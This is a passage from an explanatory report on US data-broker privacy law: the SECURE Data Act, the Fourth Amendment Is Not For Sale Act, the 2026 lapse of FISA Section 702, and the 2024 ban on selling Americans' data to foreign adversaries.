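- the sale of her data, including sales to government agencies;
- fully automated decisions that deny her health care, rental housing or a job.

The opt-out from automated decisions does not apply if a human takes any part in the decision, or if the decision is about a loan, insurance or college admission. "Sale" means an exchange for money, so two brokers that swapped files would not be selling them. A consumer could make two free requests of each kind per year to each company, after which the company could charge or refuse.

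The bill reverses the default for sensitive data, so a company would need a person's consent before using it. Sensitive data includes data that reveals a health diagnosis, race, religion, sexual orientation or immigration status, genetic and biometric data used to identify someone, location data accurate to within 1,750 feet, and data collected from anyone under 16. Parents would decide for children and younger teenagers.

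This could be the bill's most important rule for brokers. A broker that held the movements of Jane's phone would need her consent, but it has no relationship with her through which to ask. The bill does not settle whether the broker could rely on a box she had ticked in a weather app. If it could, the rule would change little, because people tick such boxes without reading them. The rule's effect on health data would also depend on interpretation. A blood sugar log may well disclose a diabetes diagnosis, but a broker could argue that a marketing segment called "Diabetes Interest" discloses nothing because it is only a guess about her.

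The bill limits collection to what is necessary for the purposes a company has disclosed. Kerry objects that this lets companies set their own limits through catchall language in their privacy policies. A flashlight app could collect Jane's location if its policy listed advertising as a purpose. The bill still sets a weak limit, because the company can't later use her data for something incompatible with what it disclosed unless she agrees.

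### The registry and the definition of a broker

Brokers would have to register with the FTC within a year and report what categories of data they sell, whether they check their buyers, and any breaches they disclosed to a government in the past year. The KIDS Act registry covers nearly the same facts, but only for brokers that sell data about known minors. The FTC would publish a searchable list with links to each broker's privacy policy and instructions for making requests.

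A company counts as a broker only if it both handles data about people who are not its customers or users and earns at least half of its revenue from selling that data. A company with $10 billion in revenue, $4 billion of it from such sales, would not have to register, while one with $30 million in revenue and $16 million from such sales would. The rule therefore favors large, diversified companies, which may hold far more data. ADPPA avoided much of this problem by also counting a company as a broker if it made money from data on more than five million people that it had not collected from those people.

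Small brokers could fall outside the bill altogether. In January, California's privacy agency announced a case against a broker that sold lists of people with Alzheimer's disease. A company with files on only 90,000 such people would fall below both of the federal bill's size thresholds.

Another provision would weaken deletion rights against data brokers in particular. A company that got Jane's data from someone other than Jane could satisfy her deletion request by keeping the data and using it only for purposes the bill exempts, such as preventing fraud, harassment and other illegal activity. Brokers get nearly all their data from sources other than the people it describes, so they might never have to delete anything. The DELETE Act also has an exception for fraud checks, but it would require brokers to delete all other data.

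The bill would not cover much of Jane's file. It excludes information lawfully available in government records, such as her house purchase and boating license, and exempts financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Courts and regulators have treated credit bureaus as financial institutions under that law, so Equifax could claim that the exemption covers its marketing business as well as its credit files. The GUARD Financial Data Act, a companion bill from Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee, would give people similar rights against financial companies, and both bills would have to pass to close that gap.

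### Enforcement and Section 15

Only the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the bill, and they would have to send a company written notice of a violation and wait 45 days before suing. If the company fixed the problem in that time and promised in writing not to repeat it, it would face no penalty for the violation. A broker that ignored Jane's opt-out and sold her data for a year could stop within 45 days of the notice, make the promise and owe nothing for that year. The authorities could sue if it later broke the promise.

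Defenders can point out that many small companies break privacy rules by accident and that several states also give companies a chance to fix violations. In a letter opposing the bill, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) objected that many of those states let the grace period expire after a few years, while the federal one would be permanent. Companies could wait to comply until someone noticed a violation. The bill is stronger than current federal law in one respect, because the FTC could seek fines for a first offense that a company did not fix. It usually cannot do that under the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

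Section 15, a single sentence, bars states from keeping or enforcing any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act". Courts can read such words broadly. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that a similar phrase in the airline deregulation law stopped states from using their consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. In other cases the Court has limited the phrase's reach, because nearly everything relates to everything else in some way.

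The bill would clearly displace the general privacy laws of California and other states, along with California's new system for sending one deletion request to every broker. Specialized laws would probably be at risk too. The law firm Finnegan discusses the possible effect on Illinois's biometric law and a Washington State law on health data. Pallone said the section would also invalidate state laws on wiretapping, robocalls, data breach notices and children's online safety. That is the broadest reading, and a court might decide that a robocall law concerns phone calls more than personal data. But companies would certainly argue for the broad reading, and states would have to defend their laws case by case.

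The bill would also repeal the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, a federal law that lets people sue companies that reveal what they watched.

### The hearing of June 3

At a House subcommittee hearing on the bill on June 3, Joyce said that the working group had spent 15 months on the text and reviewed more than 250 written responses. Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, complained that the group had left Democrats out (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing on SECURE Data Act*).

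Business witnesses used the state laws to argue for the bill. Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for companies that sell software to other businesses, counted one state privacy law in force when the committee approved ADPPA and five when APRA appeared. By the hearing, 22 states had passed one, and 21 of those laws share the same structure, which the SECURE Data Act copies. Ashli Watts, head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, said that her state's law had passed unanimously under a Republican legislature and a Democratic governor. She argued that small businesses cannot afford to follow 50 different laws. More than 120 state and local chambers supported the bill.

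There is some tension in this case, because if 21 laws are nearly alike, following them all should not be so hard. Goodloe answered that states had amended the laws at least 30 times and that their common structure was starting to break down. The cost figures are less persuasive. Watts told the committee that fragmented laws may cost the economy $1 trillion. That matches a 2022 estimate of costs over ten years from ITIF, a technology policy think tank that favors a single national standard. ITIF still argues, in *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026), that differing state laws keep raising compliance costs.

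The stronger argument for the bill is that it would help the well over 100 million Americans who live in states without a general privacy law. Tyler Bridegan, who ran privacy enforcement for the Texas attorney general until the end of 2025, said that in more than half of the states companies can by default collect and use sensitive data as they please. If Jane lived in one of those states, even a weak federal law with two kinds of enforcer would be an improvement for her.

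Fitzgerald, speaking for EPIC, said the bill would be worse than no federal law. Her son's soccer teams require parents to download an app, and a parent who dislikes its terms can only refuse the app. She wanted a rule limiting what the app may collect. She also said the state laws took their common structure from a draft that technology companies wrote in Washington State and then promoted elsewhere. Guthrie denied that the federal bill originated that way. Kerry confirms that a failed Washington bill became the template for the state laws, beginning with Virginia's in 2021, but does not confirm that companies wrote it.

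Her claim that the bill is weaker than the weakest state law is probably exaggerated. Kerry, another critic of the bill, calls it a composite of state laws that comes close to the lowest common denominator.

California's agency made the most concrete case about what people would lose. Twelve states require companies to honor a browser signal that opts a person out of data sales on every site they visit. The federal bill would replace that duty with a study due in three years. More than 280,000 Californians had already used the state's deletion system, and they would have to go back to writing to brokers one at a time. The agency overstated its case when it listed genetic data as unprotected, because the bill covers genetic data when a company uses it to identify someone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which also objected to the limits ADPPA and APRA would have put on state laws, has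 long shared the agency's basic position and wants a federal law that sets a minimum states can exceed.

Two Republicans also had doubts about the bill's notice-and-consent model, though neither opposed the bill. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), Kat Cammack of Florida said there should be "a blatant opt-in" before companies share people's data. Cliff Bentz of Oregon admitted that he scrolls through online policies and clicks "yes".

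The bill has not moved since. At the end of August, LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) listed 11 sponsors, all Republicans, and no action after the bill's referral to the Energy and Commerce and Judiciary Committees in April. *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), an October article by the compliance software company Captain Compliance, counted 49 federal privacy proposals in this Congress, two of which had become law. One deals with intimate images posted without consent and the other with the sale of data about mortgage applicants. The SECURE Data Act will expire on January 3, 2027, along with the other pending proposals.

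### Why preemption and lawsuits trade against each other

Companies most want a federal ceiling that blocks stronger state laws, and privacy groups most want people to be able to sue, so each side can give the other what it wants. A group that accepts a ceiling can no longer seek a stronger state law, so it wants enforcement that does not depend on who runs an agency. Companies that accept lawsuits want to face them under one law instead of many. Kerry thinks no comprehensive bill can pass without this exchange. He is not a neutral judge, because he helped propose it in a 2020 Brookings report, but the record so far supports him.

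Negotiators cannot win over everyone on their own side. California opposed ADPPA because it would preempt state laws, and Cantwell opposed it because it limited lawsuits. APRA gave Cantwell better terms on lawsuits, which helped turn Cruz and the House Republican leaders against it. McMorris Rodgers then cut the civil rights section to win back Republicans, but lost Democrats and their allies. The SECURE Data Act would preempt state laws without allowing private lawsuits, so it has kept the support of business groups and most committee Republicans but has no Democratic sponsor. It would need Democratic votes in the Senate unless the Senate changes its rules.

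The trade has become harder to make since 2022. The main objection to a federal ceiling then came from one state, but officials in about 20 others now have laws to defend. Companies can also ask why Congress should go further than the 21 similar state laws, none of which lets individuals sue. But as more states pass laws, a single standard should become more valuable to companies, and they may eventually make concessions to get it.

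Some state officials would accept a federal law that preempts their own if it were strong enough. Phil Weiser, Colorado's Democratic attorney general, was willing to support one with protections at least as strong as his state's. Pallone, who attacked the SECURE Data Act at the hearing, said he would still support a compromise like the earlier bills. Their positions suggest that the strength of the federal rules matters as much as preemption itself. A strict data minimization rule might persuade some states to accept a preemptive law with weaker rights to sue, but it would also cost companies more than the current bill would.

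Nineteen days after the hearing, Guthrie and Pallone reached their deal on the KIDS Act by leaving out both halves of the exchange. They could do this because many Republicans wanted a children's safety law even without a national standard. On general privacy, business groups mainly want a national standard, and a bill that set only a floor would add another law to the existing 22 they have to follow.

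## Government purchases of personal data: the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act and Section 702

The SECURE Data Act would let people opt out of the sale of their data to government agencies, but only by asking each company separately. Other bills would instead restrict the agencies by closing what critics call the *data broker loophole*, which allows police forces and intelligence agencies to buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. The House passed one such bill in April 2024, but the Senate never took it up. In 2026 supporters tied the issue to the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and that section lapsed in June.

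### How buying gets around the warrant rule

The Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before a search, which means convincing a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that this protection does not usually extend to information people have given to a company, such as bank records (*United States v. Miller*, 1976) or the phone numbers they dial (*Smith v. Maryland*, 1979). Under this *third-party doctrine*, anyone who gives information to a bank or phone company takes the risk that the company will pass it on.

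The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). While investigating a series of store robberies around Detroit, the FBI obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had used, with nearly 13,000 location points. The agents had a court order, which required them to show only reasonable grounds to think the records were relevant. The Court ruled 5 to 4 that obtaining a week or more of such records is a search and generally requires a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that people do not really choose to share their movements with a phone company, because the phone records them automatically. He called the ruling narrow and said it did not address collection for national security.

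In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court did not consider government purchases of data. The FBI had compelled Carpenter's phone companies to produce his location records, whereas a data broker sells willingly. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy commercial data for intelligence work. Critics answer that the Court was worried about how much the records reveal, which is the same when an agency buys them. The Supreme Court has not decided whether such purchases require a warrant.

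The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 leaves a similar gap. It generally bars phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without a court order or other legal process. But it lets them share records other than message contents with anyone else, and it does not bind brokers that receive those records. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 4639, Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act* (2023) describes the bill as filling this gap by barring agencies from buying from third parties what providers may not disclose to them directly. *Support the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act* (2023), from the advocacy group Free Press Action, attributes the gap to the law's age, since Congress wrote it before anything like today's apps and digital brokers existed.

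Suppose a detective wants to know where Jane Doe spent last month. The detective needs a warrant to get her location records from her phone company. But Jane's weather app has been sending her location to a broker, and the police department can buy a subscription to the broker's database. The detective can then find her records by looking up the phone that spends every night at her address. No judge reviews the search, and Jane probably won't hear of it.

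### What agencies buy

The fullest official account comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the 18 intelligence agencies. In a report by a panel of outside advisers, ODNI (2022) acknowledged that the agencies were acquiring "a significant amount" of commercial data, including social media data. The office released a censored version in June 2023, after pressure from Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and a public records request from EPIC (Baumohl, 2023, *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*).

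The panel listed contracts in which the FBI paid ZeroFox for alerts about social media posts and the DIA bought services from LexisNexis. The DIA also funded another agency's purchase of phone location data. The DIA kept the American records separate and had let its staff search them five times in two and a half years.

Agencies treated such data as "publicly available" because anyone could buy it, so their rules protected it less than data they collected themselves. The panel thought this reasoning made sense for newspapers but no longer worked for data on the movements of millions of phones. It noted that the government could once have learned such things only by investigating a particular person, if at all. It also found that the agencies had no catalog of their purchases, and earlier attempts to compile one from contracts had failed.

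In March 2023 then-FBI director Christopher Wray told senators that the bureau had bought location data derived from advertising in the past but was no longer doing so. That September the Homeland Security Department's inspector general found that Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Secret Service had used purchased phone location data without following their own privacy rules. In January 2024 Wyden published a letter in which the National Security Agency confirmed that it bought records of Americans' internet traffic. These records show which computers connected to each other, but not what was in the messages. The agency said it did not buy location data from phones it knew to be in the United States. By March 2026 the FBI's position had changed, and its current director, Kash Patel, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the bureau buys commercially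 available information.

In May 2024 the intelligence agencies adopted a common framework for commercially available information (CAI), with stricter requirements for "Sensitive CAI", meaning data that poses a greater risk to privacy and civil liberties (ODNI, 2024). The framework is an improvement on having no common rules, but it still lets agencies buy a person's location history without a judge's approval, and any later administration can rewrite it. Agencies are also becoming less limited by how much data their staff have time to read, and EPIC (2026) warns that the government wants to use AI on data it has bought from brokers.

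### What the bill would forbid

Wyden and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, introduced the first Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2021. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced the version that got furthest, H.R. 4639, in July 2023. The House-passed *Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act* would stop police forces at every level of government, and all intelligence agencies, from obtaining certain records from a third party "in exchange for anything of value". That phrase includes subscriptions and license fees, so an agency could not rent access to a database instead of buying a copy.

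The ban covers account records, the contents of messages and location information, if the data came from a phone or internet provider, an online account or someone's device. It protects everyone in the United States and Americans abroad. It also covers data without names if someone could identify the person by combining it with other information. Location data, for example, usually comes with a phone's advertising ID instead of its owner's name.

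The bill includes provisions meant to keep agencies from getting around its ban. The ban would apply no matter how many brokers had passed the data along. Agencies outside law enforcement and intelligence could not buy records and hand them to the police. Courts could not accept as evidence the records or anything the police found by using them. If purchased location data led officers to a storage unit, for example, the prosecutor could not use what the officers found inside.

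The agency could still go to court to make a broker hand over Jane's records, but it would have to meet the same standard that applies to her phone company. If several standards could apply, the court would have to use the strictest. The detective would therefore need a warrant for records of Jane's movements, whichever company held them.

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would make FISA the only legal way for the government to obtain Americans' location data, browsing history and search history for foreign intelligence. The bill lists Section 702 among the permitted procedures, so its sponsors would have to revise that clause if Congress does not renew Section 702.

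The bill exempts four kinds of data:

- posts that people have made public on social media;
- government records open to the public, and information from widely distributed media;
- data for a background check, if the person has agreed in writing and the agency destroys it afterward;
- data from automated license plate readers, which are cameras that record passing cars.

The exemption for public records would protect much of what companies like LexisNexis sell, such as addresses and property records. The exemption for license plate readers is harder to justify. Police could still buy a history of where cameras had recorded Jane's car, which would have more gaps than phone records but over several weeks could show where she works, worships and sees a doctor. The exemption for public posts could also weaken one of the bill's original aims. Wyden and Paul had presented the bill partly as a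 check on Clearview AI, which built a face recognition service for police from photos it copied from websites, but the House text would probably not cover photos that people had posted publicly.

The ban also covers only police and intelligence agencies. During the pandemic the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention bought phone location data to study people's movements, and it could do so again as long as it did not give the records to the police.

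### Two attempts to pass it

Davidson and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, first tried to limit purchases through the defense authorization bill. In July 2023 the House adopted, by voice vote, their amendment to stop the Defense Department from buying data that it would otherwise need a warrant, court order or subpoena to obtain. House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final bill that December. The same bill extended Section 702 by four months, in a provision that Singh's summary for a news service places on page 2,353, so the bill's must-pass status helped the surveillance program but not the limit on purchases.

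The House Judiciary Committee approved the separate bill, H.R. 4639, in July 2023 with no votes against. The House Intelligence Committee shared jurisdiction over the bill but never reported it, according to GovInfo's *Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act*.

The four-month extension expired in April 2024, giving Davidson another chance to pass the purchase ban. Supporters wanted to add it to the bill renewing Section 702, a bill the intelligence agencies badly wanted. House leaders refused to allow that amendment but agreed to a separate vote on the ban. On April 12 the House rejected, by a tie of 212 to 212, a different amendment that would have required a warrant to search Section 702 data for Americans' communications. It then voted to renew the program for two years. Five days later it passed the purchase ban, H.R. 4639, by 219 to 199.

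The order of the votes probably decided the bill's fate. LegiScan's *Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act* records that the Senate received H.R. 4639 on April 18. The Senate passed the renewal of Section 702 on April 20, and President Joe Biden signed it the same day. Senators who wanted the renewal could get it without accepting the purchase ban. The Senate never voted on H.R. 4639, which expired in January 2025.

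Both parties split on the House vote. The bill's sponsors included Democrats Jerrold Nadler, Zoe Lofgren, Pramila Jayapal and Jacobs, and Republicans Davidson, Andy Biggs and Thomas Massie. Several of these Republicans belong to their party's right wing, and Jayapal led the House's progressive caucus. The two groups disagree on most other issues, but both distrust agencies that can investigate people without a judge's approval.

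The opponents also came from both parties, and many of them had worked closely with the agencies. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Intelligence Committee, Mike Turner of Ohio and Jim Himes of Connecticut, opposed the bill, as did the Biden administration. The National Sheriffs' Association wrote to members of Congress against it. RELX, which owns LexisNexis and sells search tools to police, also opposed it, and had earlier sought an exemption from ADPPA for its police business.

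RELX had an obvious financial motive to oppose the bill, but it is hard to show that its lobbying mattered much. The administration and the intelligence committees had their own reasons to oppose it and could reach senators directly. The industry also lost the House vote. The Senate's refusal to act is easier to explain by the priority its leaders gave to renewing Section 702.

### The case for letting agencies buy

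The administration argued that private companies and foreign intelligence services could still buy the same data, so the bill would give Americans little privacy while depriving their own agencies of useful information. It also considered the bill's exceptions too narrow to work in practice. Law enforcement groups added that delays can be fatal, for example when officers are trying to find a kidnapped child. The ODNI panel criticized the agencies' rules but did not recommend a ban, writing that the intelligence community "cannot willingly blind itself to this information" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2023).

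Supporters of the bill reply that a government, unlike a marketer, can arrest, prosecute and deport people. The panel also warned, according to CBS News, that commercial data could help the government "peer into private lives" to a degree that may exceed constitutional traditions. The comparison with foreign buyers lost some force a week after the House vote, when Congress restricted brokers' sales to foreign adversaries, showing that it could limit those sales too.

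The argument about delay is weaker than it first appears, because the bill would leave two existing rules in place. *Carpenter* lets police act without a warrant in an emergency, and the 1986 law lets phone companies volunteer records when someone is in danger of death or serious injury. If a child is missing, officers can usually get the location of a suspect's phone at once from the phone company, which often has better data than a broker.

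The bill would restrict police more when they do not yet have a suspect. An analyst with a location database can look for phones that were near two bombings a month apart. The analyst could not get a warrant for each person first, because no one knows whose phones will turn up. Losing this kind of search would hurt investigators, but it is also the kind civil libertarians most object to, because the analyst must examine the movements of thousands of innocent people to find one or two suspects. The disagreement is hard to resolve with evidence because the agencies have not published a count of the cases in which purchased data made the difference. Publishing one would help defenders of the purchases if the data is as valuable as they claim.

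### Montana

In May 2025 Montana became the first state to close the loophole for its own agencies. Senate Bill 282 bars state and local authorities from buying certain electronic data, such as precise locations and the contents of communications, that they would otherwise need legal process to get. They can still obtain it with the person's consent, a search warrant or an investigative subpoena approved by a judge. The law is broader than the federal bill in that it binds government bodies in general, not only the police.

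Conditions in Montana favored the bill. The state constitution expressly protects privacy, and in 2013 the legislature was the first to require a warrant for tracking a phone's location. Montana also has no intelligence agency to lobby against such a law. A Republican legislature and governor approved the bill, which is consistent with the federal bill's support from the right.

However, a state cannot control what federal agencies buy, so the FBI could still buy the location history of a phone in Billings. If Montana's police solve crimes about as well as before, the sheriffs' objections about public safety will look weaker, although a small state that made few purchases to begin with is not an ideal test.

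### Section 702 and the search of Americans' messages

Section 702 is a separate source of data about Americans, but like data purchases, it raises the question of when agencies need a judge's approval. Many of the same legislators lead the campaigns to change the rules for both. Under Section 702, agencies choose foreign targets abroad and require American phone and internet companies to hand over the targets' communications. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to government figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time but does not review each target.

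If Jane emails a cousin in Madrid whom the agencies have targeted, they collect her message too. The FBI can later search the collection for her email address without a warrant. Supporters say this is lawful because the government already holds the data. *Section 702*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, compares it to checking a tax return that the tax agency already has, and notes that the surveillance court has ruled four times that such a search is not a separate Fourth Amendment event. But in a decision made public in January 2025, a federal trial judge in New York found that such searches had violated the Fourth Amendment in a terrorism case.

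The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. Defenders of Section 702 credit the drop to reforms such as those in the 2024 renewal, which House Intelligence Committee Democrats say made more than 50 changes. They have some basis for this, although reported searches rose 34 percent from 2024 to 2025, which the government called a slight increase. Goitein (2026), testifying for the Brennan Center, countered that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher.

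The low count also supports requiring warrants, because about 20 searches a day seems manageable for a court. Opponents would reply that many searches come too early in an investigation for agents to show probable cause. A warrant rule would therefore prevent some searches, just as the purchase ban would.

The 2024 renewal also expanded the program. Goitein said it let the government compel help from "a dizzying range" of American companies and organizations. The expansion made critics less willing to accept another renewal without changes.

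### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702's two-year renewal was due to end on April 20, 2026. President Trump wanted Congress to extend the program without changes, but members of both parties objected. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), one bill, H.R. 8035, would extend Section 702 unchanged, and another, S. 3893, would require warrants to search for Americans' communications and narrow the range of companies that must help with surveillance.

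The Government Surveillance Reform Act (S. 4082) revived a 2023 bill that would have required warrants for those searches and barred agencies from buying Americans' data from brokers. EPIC's *FISA Section 702* notes the group's endorsement of the earlier version. Combining the two reforms is useful because, under the warrant rule alone, the FBI would need a judge's approval to search for Jane's emails but could still buy her location history.

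Leaders did not let members vote on these changes. They repeatedly tried to advance renewals without allowing amendments, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*. Congress passed two short extensions in the spring, the second running to June 12. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and political ally, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. Democratic support for the renewal collapsed, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). On June 11 the House failed to pass an extension, and Section 702 lapsed the next day for the first time since Congress created it in 2008.

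Pulte's appointment only partly explains the dispute, mainly its timing. Many Republicans opposed the extension, so losing even some of the 147 House Democrats who had voted for renewal in 2024 was enough to defeat it. But the demand for warrants is much older than the appointment, and it had nearly succeeded in 2024, when the vote was tied.

The lapse had little immediate effect because the surveillance court had approved a new one-year certification in March. Under the law's transition rules, orders already in force continue until they expire, on March 17, 2027 by the Brennan Center's calculation. Supporters of renewal had warned that companies might stop cooperating, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the court can still compel them and that they keep their protection from lawsuits. In 2008 the court enforced an order issued under an earlier surveillance law after that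 law had expired. A company that refused could face fines of $250,000 a day or more, according to the Brennan Center.

After March, agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the person was a foreign power or its agent. That would be a drastic change for a program with about 350,000 targets. On June 6 Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairs of the Senate Intelligence and Judiciary committees, urged the administration to prepare an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap if necessary.

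### The defense bill again

In the November elections, Democrats won control of the House and Senate, starting in January 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Himes, who expects to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants to renew Section 702 before then because he predicts that the next Congress would pass "a very different 702". Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also wants a renewal this year. Himes's prediction suggests that even some supporters of the program expect there to be enough votes for reform in 2027.

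Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Politico that the plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. The House had passed its version, H.R. 8800, in July, and by mid-November negotiators from both chambers were working on a final text. Many members who voted against the extension in June might accept it as part of a bill that authorizes defense programs.

Three senior officials, including the director of national intelligence, urged Congress to restore the program, warning that delay would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad. NPR quoted the government as saying that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 information. These claims support keeping the program, but they are weaker evidence that Congress must renew it by December, since collection can continue until March. They also do not show that requiring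 a warrant to search Americans' data would reduce what agencies learn about foreign targets.

On November 12, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups asked negotiators to leave the renewal out. They wrote that adding it without adequate debate would be "a serious procedural and substantive failure". They asked Congress to require a warrant or other court order for searches of Americans' communications and to close the data broker loophole. Wyden opposes any renewal this session without major reforms and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to achieving them.

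As of early December, Congress has not decided whether to renew Section 702 in the final defense bill. If the bill renews the section without changes, supporters of the purchase ban will lose the deadline that gives them leverage. If the bill leaves it out, the new Congress will have about ten weeks to act before the certification expires. S. 4082 will expire on January 3.

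## What Congress did pass: limits on sales to foreign adversaries and protections for officials

In April 2024, the House narrowly voted to stop American police and intelligence agencies from buying personal data. Three days later, it voted to stop brokers from selling such data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Only the second measure became law. Congress's other main restriction on brokers, from 2022, protects federal judges and their families. Both laws passed as parts of larger bills, and neither stops brokers from selling most Americans' data to most buyers.

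### What researchers could buy about American troops

A Duke University study shaped the debate over foreign buyers. In *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023) investigated how easily a foreign government could buy data about service members. With funding from the U.S. Military Academy, they searched the websites of 533 brokers listed in the Vermont and California registries for the words "military" and "veteran". They then contacted 12 brokers and bought data from three.

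The team made five purchases through an American web address and three through a ".asia" address and an internet connection in Singapore, to see whether brokers would treat a foreign buyer differently. The eight lists cost between 12 and 32 cents a record and held about 50,000 records, though some people may appear more than once.

One list contained the names and contact details of 15,000 service members, with checkboxes for 15 health conditions. A broker sold another list to the ".asia" address. It covered 5,048 people in areas that included Fort Bragg and Quantico, with their home addresses, religion, net worth, credit rating and children's ages. A foreign intelligence officer could use such a list to look for someone near a base who needs money.

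The brokers' checks varied. One said it would have to verify the team's identity unless the team paid by wire transfer. The team paid by wire, and the broker sent the data without verifying who they were. Two other brokers refused to sell because the team had no website and was not a "verified" company, but a spy with a front company might well pass that test.

The study is good evidence that brokers would sell to a stranger abroad, but it did not document any purchase by a foreign government. Singapore is not an adversary, and the wire transfers came through Duke, so a broker that checked the payment would have seen an American university's name. Stronger evidence of the danger came in April 2026, when U.S. Central Command confirmed several reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch American forces in the Persian Gulf, according to *Closing the Front Door* (Licata,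 2026).

### How the foreign adversaries act passed

Pallone introduced the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act (H.R. 7520) on March 5, 2024. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 50 to 0, and the House passed it 414 to 0 on March 20. The week before, the House had voted 352 to 65 to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell TikTok. Supporters presented the two bills as a pair, because China could otherwise buy from brokers the kind of data it might no longer get through TikTok.

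Pallone cited the Duke study in the debate (*Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024*, Congressional Record, 2024). He and McMorris Rodgers said the country still needed a comprehensive privacy law. Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, described the bill as a "small and targeted change to an otherwise free market".

The bill's narrow scope helps explain the vote. It barred sales to customers that few American companies would defend in public, but let advertisers, insurers and police keep buying. It did not override state laws or let individuals sue, so members could support it without settling the disputes that had stopped ADPPA.

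Even so, the Senate did not take it up as a separate bill. House leaders added a version to a package that included aid for Ukraine, Israel and the Indo-Pacific. The House passed the package on April 20, the Senate passed it on April 23, and Biden signed it the next day, according to Venable's *Data Restrictions in the 21st Century Peace through Strength Act* (2024). Even a bill that nobody had voted against needed a larger package to pass the Senate, so a bill's failure there does not prove that senators opposed it.

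### What the act bans

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 118–50* (2024) makes it illegal for a data broker to sell, rent, trade or otherwise provide sensitive data about anyone living in the United States to the four countries or to a company under their control. Any company with its headquarters in one of those countries counts as controlled, even if it is privately owned. So does a company based anywhere else if people or firms from those countries own at least 20 percent of it.

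Sensitive data under the law includes health, financial, genetic and biometric information, government ID numbers, private messages, and locations accurate to within 1,850 feet. It also includes race, religion, a person's activity across different websites, membership in the armed forces, and any information about someone under 17. The ban has no minimum quantity, so it covers the sale of even one person's record.

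The definition of a broker is narrower, covering only companies that provide, for something of value, data they did not collect directly from the people concerned. It has exclusions for news publishers, information available to the general public, and companies whose product is something other than sensitive data.

Sherman (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of the House's Data Broker Bill*, welcomed the bill's broad list of covered data, which came largely from ADPPA, but criticized its exemption for companies that sell their own users' data. Those companies include the phone apps that supply much of the market for location data. He pointed out that under the bill TikTok itself could legally sell Americans' data to the Chinese government, whoever owned the app. He urged the Senate to strengthen the bill, but the version that became law has the same exemption.

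The FTC enforces the act and can seek up to $53,088 per violation. Sherman doubted that the agency was suited to the work. It had about 40 privacy lawyers, its cases took years, and in 2022 only four of its employees had the high-level security clearances needed to see intelligence about foreign front companies.

### The Justice Department's rule

The executive branch was working on its own restrictions at the same time. In February 2024 Biden ordered the Justice Department to limit foreign adversaries' access to Americans' data, using a law that lets presidents restrict foreign transactions during a national emergency. The department issued its rule that December, and it took effect under President Trump on April 8, 2025. Requirements for audits and some reports followed in October. The Justice Department's *Data Security* describes the restrictions as "effectively export controls".

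The rule covers the same four countries plus Cuba and Venezuela. Unlike the 2024 act, it applies to companies that sell data about their own users. An American app that sent the advertising IDs and IP addresses of more than 100,000 users to an advertising exchange in China would violate it.

Most of the limits apply only to bulk data. According to eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the thresholds are:

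- 100 people for genomic data;
- 1,000 people for fingerprints, face scans and other biometric data;
- 1,000 devices for locations accurate to within 1,000 meters;
- 10,000 people for health or financial data;
- 100,000 people for linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number.

The count includes everything a company has provided to the same buyer over the previous 12 months, even if the company removed names or encrypted the files. There is no minimum for locations in areas the department lists as sensitive, or for data a seller markets as being about federal employees or troops.

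The rule bans data sales outright but lets companies hire staff, use contractors and accept investment from the six countries if they follow security requirements. It exempts banking and payments, official government business, and routine administration within a company, such as payroll. An online marketplace can therefore send a customer's address and card details to a Chinese merchant that is shipping her an order, but a payment company could not sell that merchant a large file of its customers' data.

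### One location file and several buyers

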